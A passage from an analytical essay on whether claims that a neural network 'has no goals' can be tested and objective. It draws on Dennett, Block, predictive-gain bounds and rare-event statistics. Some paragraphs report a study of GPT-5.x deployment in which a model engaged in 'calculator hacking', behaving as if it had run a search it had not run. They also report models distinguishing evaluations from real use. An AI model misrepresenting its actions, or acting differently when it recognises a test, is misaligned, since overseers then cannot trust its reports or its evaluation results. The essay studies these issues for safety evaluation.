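This proof depends on how MEG models an agent. A person might dance whenever the crops are dry because they believe dancing brings rain. Their MEG for rain is zero because dancing doesn't affect it, but an observer who attributes both the desire and the false belief to them can predict when they will dance. A MEG of zero therefore rules out only attributions in which the system knows what its actions do. It can also be hard to show that a network has no effect on something, since people may act on what a language model writes.

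Every goal can be checked if the class of goals is small, as with the three utility functions over whether a mouse gets the cheese. Indifference always scores zero, and preferring to get the cheese scores the same as preferring not to get it because β can be negative, so one calculation covers all three. The score is zero exactly when the mouse gets the cheese as often as it would by moving at random. A zero therefore doesn't rule out that the mouse wants warmth, or wants cheese only when it is safe.

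A researcher who has the weights can also limit the gain from goals that nobody has thought of. On average, no forecast based on the same inputs can have a lower error than the network's own output probabilities. The gain from any goal attribution is therefore at most:

*(error using the baseline) − (error using the network's own probabilities)*

Suppose a goal-free rule predicts a network's moves with an average error of 0.52 bits per move, and the network's own probabilities have an average error of 0.50. No goal attribution can then improve on the rule by more than 0.02 bits per move. Such a bound is the strongest kind of evidence for a no-goals claim, but it requires a very accurate goal-free rule. If a goal-free rule for a language model had an error 2 bits higher than the model's own probabilities, goals could account for all of the difference or none of it.

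### Ten thousand tests with no sign of a goal

Most tests use a sample of a network's outputs. Suppose researchers call an output *goal-like* if a stated goal would lead them to expect it but their baseline wouldn't. They run 10,000 independent tests and find no goal-like outputs.

Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* gives the calculation. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* tests is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

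*upper bound = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>*

If 10,000 tests produce no goal-like outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such outputs is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. The results are therefore compatible with 300 goal-like outputs in a million uses. The bound is approximately 3/*n* for *n* tests, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million tests without a goal-like output.

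Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If 3 in 10,000 outputs were goal-like, a model answering a billion queries a day would produce 300,000 goal-like outputs daily.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tests are 100 situations with the names changed, and the network treats each version alike, the upper bound is about 3 percent. It also assumes that researchers recognise every goal-like output. If they notice only half, the bound doubles from 3 to 6 in 10,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero.

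Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made a similar claim about OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They predicted that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of 0.00286 percent or more. An automated audit of about 700,000 conversations found no new type. This supports the prediction, assuming that the audit finds every type that appears at least ten times and that there are no more than ten new types.

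A behaviour at exactly that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, with a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such types of behaviour, the chance that at least one appears fewer than ten times is at most 5 percent.

The limit of ten types affects the threshold less than the audit's assumed sensitivity does, though it looks like the weaker assumption. Allowing 1,000 types would raise the threshold only to about 0.0039 percent. If it took 100 examples for the audit to detect a new type, the threshold would rise to about 0.018 percent. The evidence that the audit is sensitive enough comes from a single fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that their method would have caught this behaviour before release.

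### Whether tests resemble use

All these bounds assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs in real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behaviour came from evaluations or real use. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the records from each group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.38 percent of the real conversations. Therefore, 10,000 clean tests of the traditional kind may be a poor guide to real use.

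To make tests more realistic, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified these tests as evaluations about as rarely as it did real conversations. But the forecasts could still be badly wrong. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. If the bound of 300 cases per million were wrong by the same factor of 21, the true figure could be up to 6,300 per million.

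Even a realistic simulation can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Researchers can estimate rates that are too low to observe directly. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each query is to produce a specified behaviour, even if a typical reply doesn't show it. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to a larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten 86 percent of the time.

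Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the rate of a rare behaviour in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly long reply, and one in ten of those prompts produces a very long reply, the rate of very long replies is one in a hundred. Adding stages can measure much lower rates with far fewer tests than ordinary sampling needs. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

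Both methods need a specified behaviour and some sign of it in the sample. The mouse that seeks cheese only when a light is on shows no such sign in the dark, so researchers who watched it only in the dark would have nothing to extrapolate from and no intermediate stage to aim for, however often they watched.

### Patterns that look random

A *pseudorandom generator*, like the one behind the noise in Dennett's frame F, turns a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string. If it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the program and the seed might describe the output in a few thousand bits. The generator is secure if no fast program without the seed can distinguish its output from coin tosses noticeably better than guessing. An observer with unlimited time could try all 2<sup>256</sup> seeds, but no real computer could.

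If a mouse turned left or right according to such a generator, its turns would pass every practical test of randomness. The proof about uniformly random policies wouldn't apply, because someone with the seed could predict every turn. Researchers therefore can't establish that a policy is random just by watching it. Under cryptographic assumptions, networks can likewise contain behaviour that no efficient test can detect.

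A short generator isn't a goal, so the hidden pattern doesn't show that the mouse wants anything. It supports a limited claim that the mouse has no goals. If the generator is secure and the forecaster doesn't have the seed, no goal attribution that the forecaster has time to use can predict the turns appreciably better than even odds. This includes attributions that nobody has tried, whereas Chaitin's theorem can make it impossible to prove a claim about every program. But the result depends on the generator being secure, and nobody has proved that any generator is.

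### Claims about a list of goals

Most networks are neither random nor easy to match with a simple rule, so researchers can usually make a claim only about a specific list of goals. Suppose they write down 1,000 goal attributions and the forecasts each implies before testing, then score them on 10,000 independent inputs. Suppose also that adding a goal changes the error on any one output by at most 1 bit in either direction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, then gives at least a 95 percent chance that no goal's true average gain exceeds its measured average gain by more than 0.045 bits.

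For a million goals, the margin is still only 0.058 bits, so researchers can include many unlikely goals without widening it much. If the highest measured gain among the 1,000 goals was 0.005 bits, they could claim with 95 percent confidence that no goal on that list would improve this predictor's forecasts by an average of more than 0.05 bits per output for inputs like those tested.

Because the claim is about an average, it allows a gain of one bit on one input in twenty, so researchers who expect a goal to appear only in certain situations should test those situations separately. They can extend the claim to goals that aren't on the list only if their baseline comes close to the network's own probabilities, or if they can prove that the network has a property that rules out every useful attribution.

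## Can a network have goals that help nobody predict it?

Even if engineers proved that attributing goals to a network would not improve anybody's predictions of it, someone could object that the network might still have a goal. On this view, a goal is a state inside a system that causes its behaviour. Its usefulness for prediction is only evidence that it exists, so a network could have a goal that helps nobody predict it, just as a patient can have an infection without a fever.

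Philosophers call the inner-state view *representationalism*. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) contrasts it with *interpretationism*, the kind of view Dennett holds. Interpretationists judge a system by how it would act across many possible circumstances, including ones that never arise, rather than by how it works inside.

Representationalists and interpretationists often agree. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a *language agent*, a program that combines a language model with files that store its observations, plans and aims in plain English. One such agent, in a simulated town, had a file that included the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked each one what activities they would like. As evidence that the agent wanted a party, a representationalist can cite the sentence in the file, and an interpretationist can cite the conversations,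 which have little in common apart from the party. If the sentence had not affected the language model's output, neither would say that the agent wanted a party. They disagree only if an inner state steers the system but knowing about that state doesn't help anyone predict what the system does.

### Circumstances in which the goal would show

Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. No route is better than any other, so MEG is zero whatever the mouse does. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. They think a measure of goals should distinguish pursuing something from being able to get it, which is difficult in these examples.

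An interpretationist can reply that the goal would show in the mouse's behavior in other situations. If someone put cheese in the grid, the mouse would go to it. If someone moved the mouse far enough from the black hole to escape, a mouse that wanted to reach the hole would still head for it. The goal may even help predict the mouse in the empty grid, if the observer also attributes to it the false belief that there is cheese somewhere. A mouse with that belief will tend to try squares it hasn't visited, while a mouse that wanders at random will often retrace its steps. MEG misses this because it assumes that an agent knows what its actions do. Dennett's criterion can handle both cases unchanged, but we can then infer little about the mouse in other grids from a zero gain in the empty one.

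An agent can also be too incompetent to reveal its goal. Suppose a mouse wants cheese but picks the right direction only 51 percent of the time. Knowing its goal improves predictions over even odds by 0.0002 nats per choice, and an observer would need roughly 10,000 choices to distinguish this from luck. The interpretationist can make the task easier, perhaps by putting the cheese in front of the mouse. The measure that Everitt and colleagues introduced in 2025 is similar in that it compares what an agent does with the best that its abilities allow.

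This doesn't help with Rajcic and Søgaard's cheese-craving stone. The stone can't move, so its best option for getting cheese is its only option. If someone fitted it with wheels and a cheese detector and it then rolled towards cheese, nobody would conclude that it had wanted cheese before.

A paralysed person is a more serious problem, because the person does want things, and no change in the surroundings would make them move. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, uses such cases to separate dispositions from capacities:

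*disposition: if input i occurs, the system produces output o*

*capacity: if the system is in internal state s and input i occurs, it produces output o*

The paralysed person has no disposition to reach for food but would reach for it if their nerves worked. An interpretationist who accepts this as showing a desire has changed the criterion from predicting the actual system to predicting a repaired one. They also have to distinguish repairs that leave the original desires in place, such as reconnecting a nerve, from changes that don't, such as fitting a stone with a cheese detector. It is hard to see how they could do this without saying which part of the system the desire depends on, which would be a large concession to representationalism.

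Two aims that cancel out raise the same difficulty. Suppose a mouse wants cheese on its left exactly as much as a warm nest on its right, and goes each way half the time. An observer who knows about both desires still can't predict its direction better than chance. Changing the surroundings would reveal a desire, because the mouse will go straight to the cheese if someone takes away the nest. But suppose a network controls a lamp, and one of its components always pushes for the lamp to be on exactly as hard as another pushes for it to be off. No input would reveal either aim. An engineer could reveal one by deleting the component behind the other, but would then be predicting a different network. An interpretationist can reasonably say that the original network had no goal concerning the lamp. There is still reason for concern if further training might weaken one of the components, because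 the other could then control the lamp.

The last case is a program that plans routes through a maze to cell 417. Anyone who can read and run the code can predict every move, so attributing the goal to the program doesn't improve their predictions. Yet the program chooses each move by comparing routes to that cell, and changing the number in the code would make it go to a different one.

The interpretationist can reply, as with AlphaGo's network, by choosing a weaker predictor who can't run the program. They can also deny that this code is a goal-free description, because it names a target. But the second reply makes whether the program has a goal depend on what is in the code, as the representationalist said.

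A no-goals claim can answer the objections from the empty grid and the black hole by covering more inputs. That isn't enough for the paralysed person, the lamp and the planner. Anyone who wants "no goals" to rule out such cases has to examine the network's insides as well as its outputs.

### A table that wants nothing

In other cases, attributing goals to a system predicts its behavior well even though it arguably has none. Block imagines a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation. A very large team of programmers first lists every possible conversation of that length in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next line. After each reply, it repeats the search using everything typed so far.

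Block suggests the programmers might write the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give if her nephew brought her in to answer silly questions. A visitor could then predict the machine's replies by thinking about what Aunt Bertha wants. But Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block also argues that a robot could work the same way, since its senses can distinguish only finitely many sequences of sights and sounds in a given time.

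Block used his example against a theory of intelligence, but it is just as much a problem for defining goals by their predictive usefulness. A program could give the same replies as his table by working out how to get what Aunt Bertha wants. Because the two behave alike, a visitor gains as much from attributing goals to the table as to the program. An engineer who can run them gains nothing in either case. Attributing goals is therefore equally useful for predicting the replies of both, whoever the predictor is, yet it is natural to say that only the program has a goal.

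*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Its behaviour does show this once a conversation runs past an hour, but Block replies that the programmers could have prepared for conversations of any length.

The lookup table is less of a worry for actual networks because it would have to be so large. If people type 3,000 words an hour from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10<sup>12,000</sup> possible hour-long texts. Even if only a tiny fraction are sensible conversations, a network with billions of weights can't store them all. It has to calculate most of its replies, but that doesn't mean it does so by pursuing a goal.

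Byrne's *Interpretivism* discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of a human body without a brain. A computer on Mars controls the body, using a vast list of what a typical human would do given each past history and present stimulus. Peacocke calls the body "a Martian marionette" and denies that it has beliefs or desires.

Byrne finds this verdict debatable. He points out that the Martians and the distance shouldn't matter, so our opinion should stay the same if someone shrank the computer and put it inside the skull. That seems right, but the shrunken computer would still use a list, so Block's objection would remain. Byrne also notes that interpretationists could let their ideal interpreter know about such disqualifying facts. The criterion would then be that attributing goals to the system predicts it well *and* nothing inside disqualifies it. Dennett himself didn't think an interpreter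 needed to look inside the head.

### Consistency instead of prediction

Some researchers interpret a system as an agent without comparing that interpretation with other ways of predicting the system. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that we know how the system works inside, and ask whether we can consistently read its internal states as beliefs that guide its actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent must act without seeing the full state of the world.

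The interpreter makes up such a problem, with hidden states of the world, rules for how they change, and a reward for each action in each state. The interpreter also assigns a belief to every internal state of the system. A belief here is a set of probabilities for the hidden states. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- When an input moves the system into a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state is the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old belief.
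- In every internal state, the system's output is the action with the highest expected long-run reward, given the assigned belief.

A toy mouse with two internal states, L and R, illustrates how a network could have a goal that helps nobody predict it. A smell from the left puts the mouse in state L and it goes left, while a smell from the right puts it in R and it goes right. The interpreter supposes that new cheese appears on a random side at every step, that the smell always comes from the side with the cheese, and that going towards the cheese earns a reward of 1. State L then stands for certainty that the cheese is on the left, and R for certainty that it is on the right. Both conditions hold, so the mouse counts as an agent that wants cheese. But the rule "it goes towards the last smell" already predicts every move, so attributing this goal to the mouse gives zero predictive gain.

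The same mouse's behavior also fits another interpretation, in which the smell always comes from the side *without* the cheese and the mouse wants to avoid cheese.

Some interpretations fail, such as one in which the cheese never moves, is equally likely to be on either side at first, and each smell has an 80 percent chance of coming from the correct side. One smell from the left should make the mouse 80 percent sure that the cheese is there, and a second should raise that to 94 percent. This interpretation fails because the mouse is in state L both times, and L can stand for only one of these beliefs. Biehl and Virgo require exact updating, so a trained network that only approximated the right probabilities would also fail.

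Their test easily handles the empty grid because an interpretation has to fit the system, not its surroundings, and a mouse can consistently believe in cheese that isn't there. The test also doesn't depend on whether anyone can run the maze program. Its weakness is that it counts systems like the toy mouse as having goals, even though we learn nothing from the supposed goal that we couldn't learn from a short rule.

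McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ignore the insides and interpret only a system's outward behaviour. They define a *teleo-environment* as an imagined world that receives the system's outputs, sends it inputs, and sometimes gives a success signal that the system can't see. It represents both what the system supposedly believes about the world and what it supposedly wants. If *S*(π, ε) is the probability that policy π succeeds at least once in teleo-environment ε, an observer may attribute ε to the system when:

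*S(π, ε) ≥ S(π′, ε) for every other policy π′*

The interpretation has to stay consistent as the system acts, and this can make the system's beliefs easy to misread. McGregor and colleagues describe an agent that has a 90 percent chance of having succeeded at its first step, but doesn't know whether it did. If it succeeded, action A would bring a second success. If it failed, only action B would bring a first. The agent needs just one success, so it should choose B, but an observer who sees this choice might wrongly conclude that the agent thinks it failed.

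Every system has at least one permissible interpretation of this kind. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues define a "doom" environment in which every policy has zero probability of success, so every policy is optimal. A repeatedly tossed coin can therefore be interpreted as acting optimally in a hopeless situation, much like the mouse in the grid without cheese.

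A stricter test would require the policy to be the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy passes this test for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. A policy that chooses at random is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is optimal, so are they, which means it is not the only optimal policy. For any deterministic policy, the observer can imagine a world in which the first departure from it leads to failure.

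Suppose a device prints "01" forever, and each step has a 50 percent chance of success as long as the device has kept to the pattern, but no chance once it breaks it. The device is certain to succeed eventually, while one that broke the pattern after ten chances would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of never succeeding. By the stricter test, printing "01" would therefore count as pursuing a goal. The verdict on a language model would depend on the setting that controls how it picks words. The model is deterministic if it always writes the most probable next word, but not if it picks words at random according to their probabilities.

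McGregor and colleagues say that their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent by saying that it believes it must do exactly what it does. Without a comparison of how productive the stance is, every network would have goals, so consistency can't replace predictive gain as a test of the no-goals claim. Consistency could still be an additional requirement on the goals that researchers propose.

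### Looking for goals inside networks

If goals are inner states, researchers should be able to look for them directly. Xu and Rivera came at this indirectly, with their classifiers for telling policies that suit some reward function from policies picked at random. If half the policies are of each kind, and a classifier gives a policy a probability *p* of having come from a reward function, the policy's score is:

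*goal-directedness = p / (1 − p)*

A policy scores 9 if the classifier gives a 90 percent probability that it came from a reward function, and 1 if that probability is 50 percent.

This test concerns what a policy does. Only the experiment with copies of Llama-2-7B examined a network's internal activity. Some copies were trained on every token of a text and others on a single token. The classifier placed copies trained on ten tokens per text between these two groups, so it had apparently detected how much of each text a copy had learned from.

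However, all the copies had learned to predict the next token in solutions to mathematics problems, and they didn't differ in whether they had been given an outcome to pursue. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a classifier can detect a goal from a network's internal activity.

Rajcic and Søgaard tried to identify what networks had learned from their weights alone. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then used other classifiers to predict from the weights which task each network had learned. Both linear and non-linear classifiers did no better than chance. They accept that the kind of classifier they used might be to blame, but they suspect that networks can carry out the same task in so many ways that their weights share no sign of it.

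This result is weak evidence against inner goals, because a network can sort points without trying to bring anything about. The weights also determine everything each network does. Someone who ran the networks on labelled points from both tasks could usually tell which task each had learned, so the weights probably contained that information in a form the classifiers couldn't use.

Their point about different ways of doing the same task is stronger. If two networks can pursue the same outcome by quite different means, a classifier that detects the goal in one may miss it in the other, so a negative result would not show that a network had no goal. They also argue that a system's internals may not determine its goal. For example, an astronaut may think of her destination as the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus.

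Animals, too, can reach a goal without storing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that the brains of mice tracked their progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that the mice could use this tracking to reach several different outcomes without representing any of them explicitly. A researcher who looked only for a stored representation of the outcome would not have found one, even though the mice reliably reached it.

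## Can a no-goals claim be objective if it is relative to a predictor?

Whether a brain or a network stores a record of its progress through a task doesn't depend on who examines it. Whether a goal attribution improves predictions does seem to depend on who is predicting. That suggests an argument that no claim about a network's goals can be objective:

1. A system has goals if, and only if, attributing goals to it helps to predict it.
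2. Attributing goals helps only relative to a predictor, a baseline, a set of inputs and a choice of target variables.
3. Nothing that is relative in this way is objective.

If all three premises are true, whether a network has goals is not an objective matter. People who think goals are inner states reject the first premise. Dennett accepts it, so to maintain that the matter is objective, he must reject one of the other two.

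In *True Believers*, Dennett held that belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can discern it only by taking the intentional stance and can confirm it only by checking how well the stance predicts. Observers can choose whether to take the stance, but they don't decide whether its predictions come true. Dennett thought it was a mistake to assume that there are only two ways to think about belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that outsiders can only guess at. On the other, it is like having style or talent, where people tend to say that the answer depends on what you're interested in.

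### Patterns without a predictor

Someone might argue that usefulness doesn't need a predictor, because a pattern can exist without anyone using it. Dennett's test for real patterns requires only that a shorter description of the data exist. The philosopher John Haugeland objected that Dennett was conflating patterns that an observer recognises with patterns that are independent of any observer's limits. Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, answered that every series that isn't mathematically random has a pattern that some possible observer could recognise. These possible observers range up to what he called the "maximal observer", the whole universe considered as an observer, so a pattern's existence doesn't depend on any particular person's limits.

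This works for patterns in general, but not for the gain from attributing a goal. A maximal observer would find the regularities in a chess program's moves and could also calculate every move from the program, so it would gain nothing by supposing that the program wants to win. Nozick's Martians were in the same position. Without limits on the predictor there is no gain to measure, so the second premise seems true.

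Dennett thought it "intolerable" that something could be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. Judging goals by predictive gain has this consequence, but it is easier to tolerate if we name the predictor. "Attributing a goal to this program helps a human opponent" and "attributing a goal to this program doesn't help someone running a copy of it" are both true and don't conflict.

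### Four choices that make up a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that even more depends on the observer. It defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and uses an account on which an agent has four properties. For each property, an observer has to make a choice before deciding whether a system has it. The paper calls the four choices together a *reference frame*.

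| Property | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: something separates the system from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | A stick may or may not count as part of the person using it |
| Source of action: the system's actions originate in it | Which causal variables to consider | A bird flaps its own wings, but a wrecking ball knocks over a wall |
| Normativity: the system has a goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have 20 degrees as its goal |
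| Adaptivity: the system adjusts its outputs to its inputs | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but the policy never changes |

The choice about goals matters most here. Abel and colleagues give the example of a rock with the goal of "convincing all observers that it is a rock". Observers need a further principle to exclude such goals. One that Abel and colleagues mention is Dennett's, which keeps only the descriptions that are useful for prediction or explanation. But usefulness depends on the predictor, so observers who adopt this principle must also choose a predictor.

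Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work. They make a good case that the verdict depends on the frame. Their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is less clearly right, because the choices are of different kinds.

The choice of boundary determines which system the question is about. One researcher may ask about a language model, and another about the model together with a program that keeps feeding it instructions, so they can get different answers without disagreeing. Choosing how much predictive gain makes a goal *meaningful* is like choosing how tall someone must be to count as tall. People can set different thresholds and still agree on everyone's height. Similarly, if a researcher reports a gain of 0.3 bits per output, readers can decide for themselves whether that is enough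 to speak of a goal.

People often have good reasons for choosing a particular predictor and set of inputs. An engineer deciding whether to let a network run a power station should care about the predictions its supervisors would make on the inputs a power station produces. An engineer who chose a different predictor or different inputs would be answering a question that matters less for that decision.

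### Relative, but not a matter of opinion

Velocity is objective even though it is always relative to something. If a passenger walks toward the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train travels at 30, the passenger's velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. A passenger who thinks they are walking at 5 metres per second relative to the train is wrong.

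The third premise confuses two meanings of "objective". If the word means "not relative to anything", the premise is true by definition, but then velocity isn't objective either. If it means "true whatever anyone thinks", the premise is false, because velocity is relative and yet doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The argument therefore shows only that having goals is relative, which was already its second premise, and gives no reason to think that having goals is subjective.

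Even opponents of Dennett accept that a claim can be both relative and objective. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, discuss a theory on which Smith's statement "John believes that it's raining" means that John is in the state that would normally cause Smith to say that it's raining. This makes the belief relative to Smith, but there is still a fact about whether John is in that state.

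Fodor and Lepore also reject the theory because it makes what John can believe depend on what Smith can say. A three-year-old who hears his father discuss the analytic/synthetic distinction may realise that his father has beliefs about it, even though the child can't say what they are. Predictive gain depends in a similar way on what the predictor can express. If the predictor can't express a network's goal, attributing that goal can't improve its predictions, so a gain of zero may be due to the predictor's vocabulary. That is a reason to specify the predictor, but the gain is still a matter of fact.

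Fodor and Lepore also take Dennett's view to imply that, strictly speaking, nobody has beliefs. They object that beliefs a creature doesn't really have can't help it survive. Dennett replies that the same reasoning would prove that a low centre of gravity can't help keep a sailboat from capsizing.

A popular way of describing behaviour may still predict it poorly. Dennett took the philosopher Richard Rorty to hold that the patterns people see in one another's behaviour are only in the eyes of the beholders. He asked how Rorty would then distinguish everyday psychology from astrology, whose followers also see elaborate patterns in human affairs. Dennett's answer was that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrology's patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others". Similarly, every engineer in a company might find it natural to say that a network wants something, even if a short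 goal-free rule would predict the network better.

A goal-directedness score can depend on the researcher's framework and still be objective once that framework is fixed, just as a car's speed is objective once it is specified relative to the road. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively" because a measurement shows only how a system relates to the framework used to model it and doesn't reveal an underlying property of the system. They are right to object when someone treats a score as a fact about the network alone, for example by quoting the network's MEG without naming the target variables.

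They also argue that the idea of wanting something is too vague to measure, since it is unclear whether wanting cheese tomorrow, or wanting cheese only with olives, counts as wanting cheese. Experiments can't settle how to use the words, but researchers testing a no-goals claim can treat cheese now, cheese tomorrow and cheese with olives as separate goal attributions and test each one. If none improves the predictions, it doesn't matter which of them counts as wanting cheese.

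Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can have practical value if researchers are open about their assumptions. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic multi-agent simulations, without attributing mental states to the agents. This approach wouldn't avoid the problem of relativity, because researchers have to choose what to simulate. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the results matter only as far as the simulation resembles real use.

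In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) answers the worry that goal attribution is mere interpretation by pointing out that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit. This answers the charge of subjectivity well, since anyone can repeat the calculation and check it. But the result is still relative to a predictor, and a researcher's explicit choices can still be poor. Clark also notes that such a measure shows only that a system's behaviour is close to maximising *some* objective, which need not be the system's own.

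Some readers of Dennett say that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. They usually add that there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance works for a given observer. Together, these claims mean only that the question of whether a system is an agent is incomplete until someone names the observer. If these readers mean instead that "agent" is a category people impose on the world, the same is true of "tree", and there can still be an objective fact about how many trees are in a forest.

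### Converting one result into another

The comparison with velocity may be too generous, because physics also has laws that relate one frame to another. At everyday speeds, adding the train's velocity to the passenger's velocity relative to the train gives the passenger's velocity relative to the ground. Some quantities are the same in both frames. If two passengers walk forward through the train at 1 and 3 metres per second, their velocities differ by 2 metres per second in either frame. Abel and colleagues give no such laws for agency. Predictive gain has rules for some of the choices it depends on, but not for others.

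Predictive gain is a weighted average over inputs, so a forecaster who knows the gain for each kind of input can calculate the average for any mixture. For the mouse that seeks cheese only when a light is on, turning the light on in half of the trials instead of one in 1,000 would raise the average gain from 0.0007 nats to 0.35.

There is also an exact rule for baselines. Let *B* be a baseline, *R* a goal-free rule and *G* a goal attribution. For the same predictor and inputs, adding *R* and then *G* reduces the error by the same total as adding *G* and then *R*:

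*(gain of R over B) + (gain of G over B and R) = (gain of G over B) + (gain of R over B and G)*

For the thermostat, with even odds as *B*, both sides are 0.69 + 0. A researcher who knows any three of these gains can work out the fourth. This is less convenient than the law for velocities, which requires only the train's speed, because the researcher also has to measure how much the rule adds to the goal.

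The number of bits a goal saves can depend on the language in which we measure description length, but only within a limit. If a 1,000-bit program can translate descriptions from one language into another, the shortest description in the second language is at most 1,000 bits longer than in the first. Suppose a program of the same length can translate in the other direction, and neither program turns goal attributions into goal-free rules or the reverse. Then changing the language can alter the saving from a goal by at most 2,000 bits. A goal that saves 10,000 bits in one language would still save at least 8,000 in the other, whereas a saving of 10 bits could disappear.

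No general rule converts one predictor's gain into another's. In the maze with 1,000 cells, the gain from knowing the target was zero for the least capable predictor, 1.99 bits per move for a more capable one, and zero for the most capable. Nobody could have calculated any of these figures from the other two alone.

A result can be objective even if no rule converts it from one predictor to another. It is a fact that chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that are harmless to people, although no general formula gives the harmful dose of every substance for every species. Without such a formula, toxicologists can't safely assume that a result for one species holds for another. Likewise, researchers who find that attributing a goal to a network doesn't help one predictor have learned something objective, but they would have to test other predictors separately.

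### One predictor, a budget, or everyone

The sentence "this network has no goals" doesn't mention a predictor, so the reader has to supply one. There are at least three ways to do this.

| No goal attribution helps ... | Objective? | Testable? | Informative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| one named predictor | Yes, once the baseline, inputs and target variables are fixed | Yes, for a stated list of goals | Only about that predictor, and very little if the predictor is badly chosen |
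| any predictor within a stated budget of memory and time | Yes, on the same conditions | Partly, because researchers may miss the best forecasting methods | Yes, if the budget covers the people and computers that matter |
| any possible predictor | Yes | Yes, and it is very easy to refute | No, because it is false of almost everything |

If a no-goals claim is relative to one named predictor, a researcher can make it true by choosing someone who can't use the goal to make predictions. A person who has never learned chess can't predict a chess program's moves any better after being told that it wants to win. The claim that the program has no goals relative to this person is objective and easy to test, but its truth depends more on the person's ignorance of chess than on the program.

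If a no-goals claim has to hold for every predictor within a budget, researchers can't pick a convenient one. Suppose the budget in the maze is 2,000 bits of memory. A predictor that uses all of it can store the network's whole policy table, so attributing a goal to the network doesn't improve its predictions. For a predictor with 800 bits of memory, attributing the goal improves predictions by 1.2 bits per move. The no-goals claim is therefore false for this budget, even though it holds for the predictor with the most memory.

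This version assumes that every predictor uses the best forecasting method within its limits, but researchers can seldom be sure they have found that method. The conclusion about the maze would also change if a planner with a target counted as a mechanistic description, because the claim about the whole budget would then be true.

A no-goals claim that covers every possible predictor favours none of them, but it holds only for networks whose outputs are pure chance. Imagine a computer that gives even odds on a thermostat's next action until someone types "it wants 65 degrees", and then predicts with the correct rule. The goal attribution improves its forecasts by 0.69 nats, so the no-goals claim is false even of the thermostat. An engineer could build a similar computer for any network whose outputs somebody could forecast better than by even odds. Stating the claim relative to a budget of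 memory and time avoids this problem, because a predictor with room to store the thermostat's rule can use it without waiting for the sentence.

People who say "every possible predictor" may mean an ideal predictor that can run any network, but then the no-goals claim would be true of every network and just as uninformative.

### Two goals that predict equally well

Even with the predictor fixed, two conflicting goal attributions might predict a network equally well. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought such conflicts between interpretations were harmless. He compared them to differences between temperature scales. Air at 0 degrees Celsius is also at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, which doesn't make temperature any less real.

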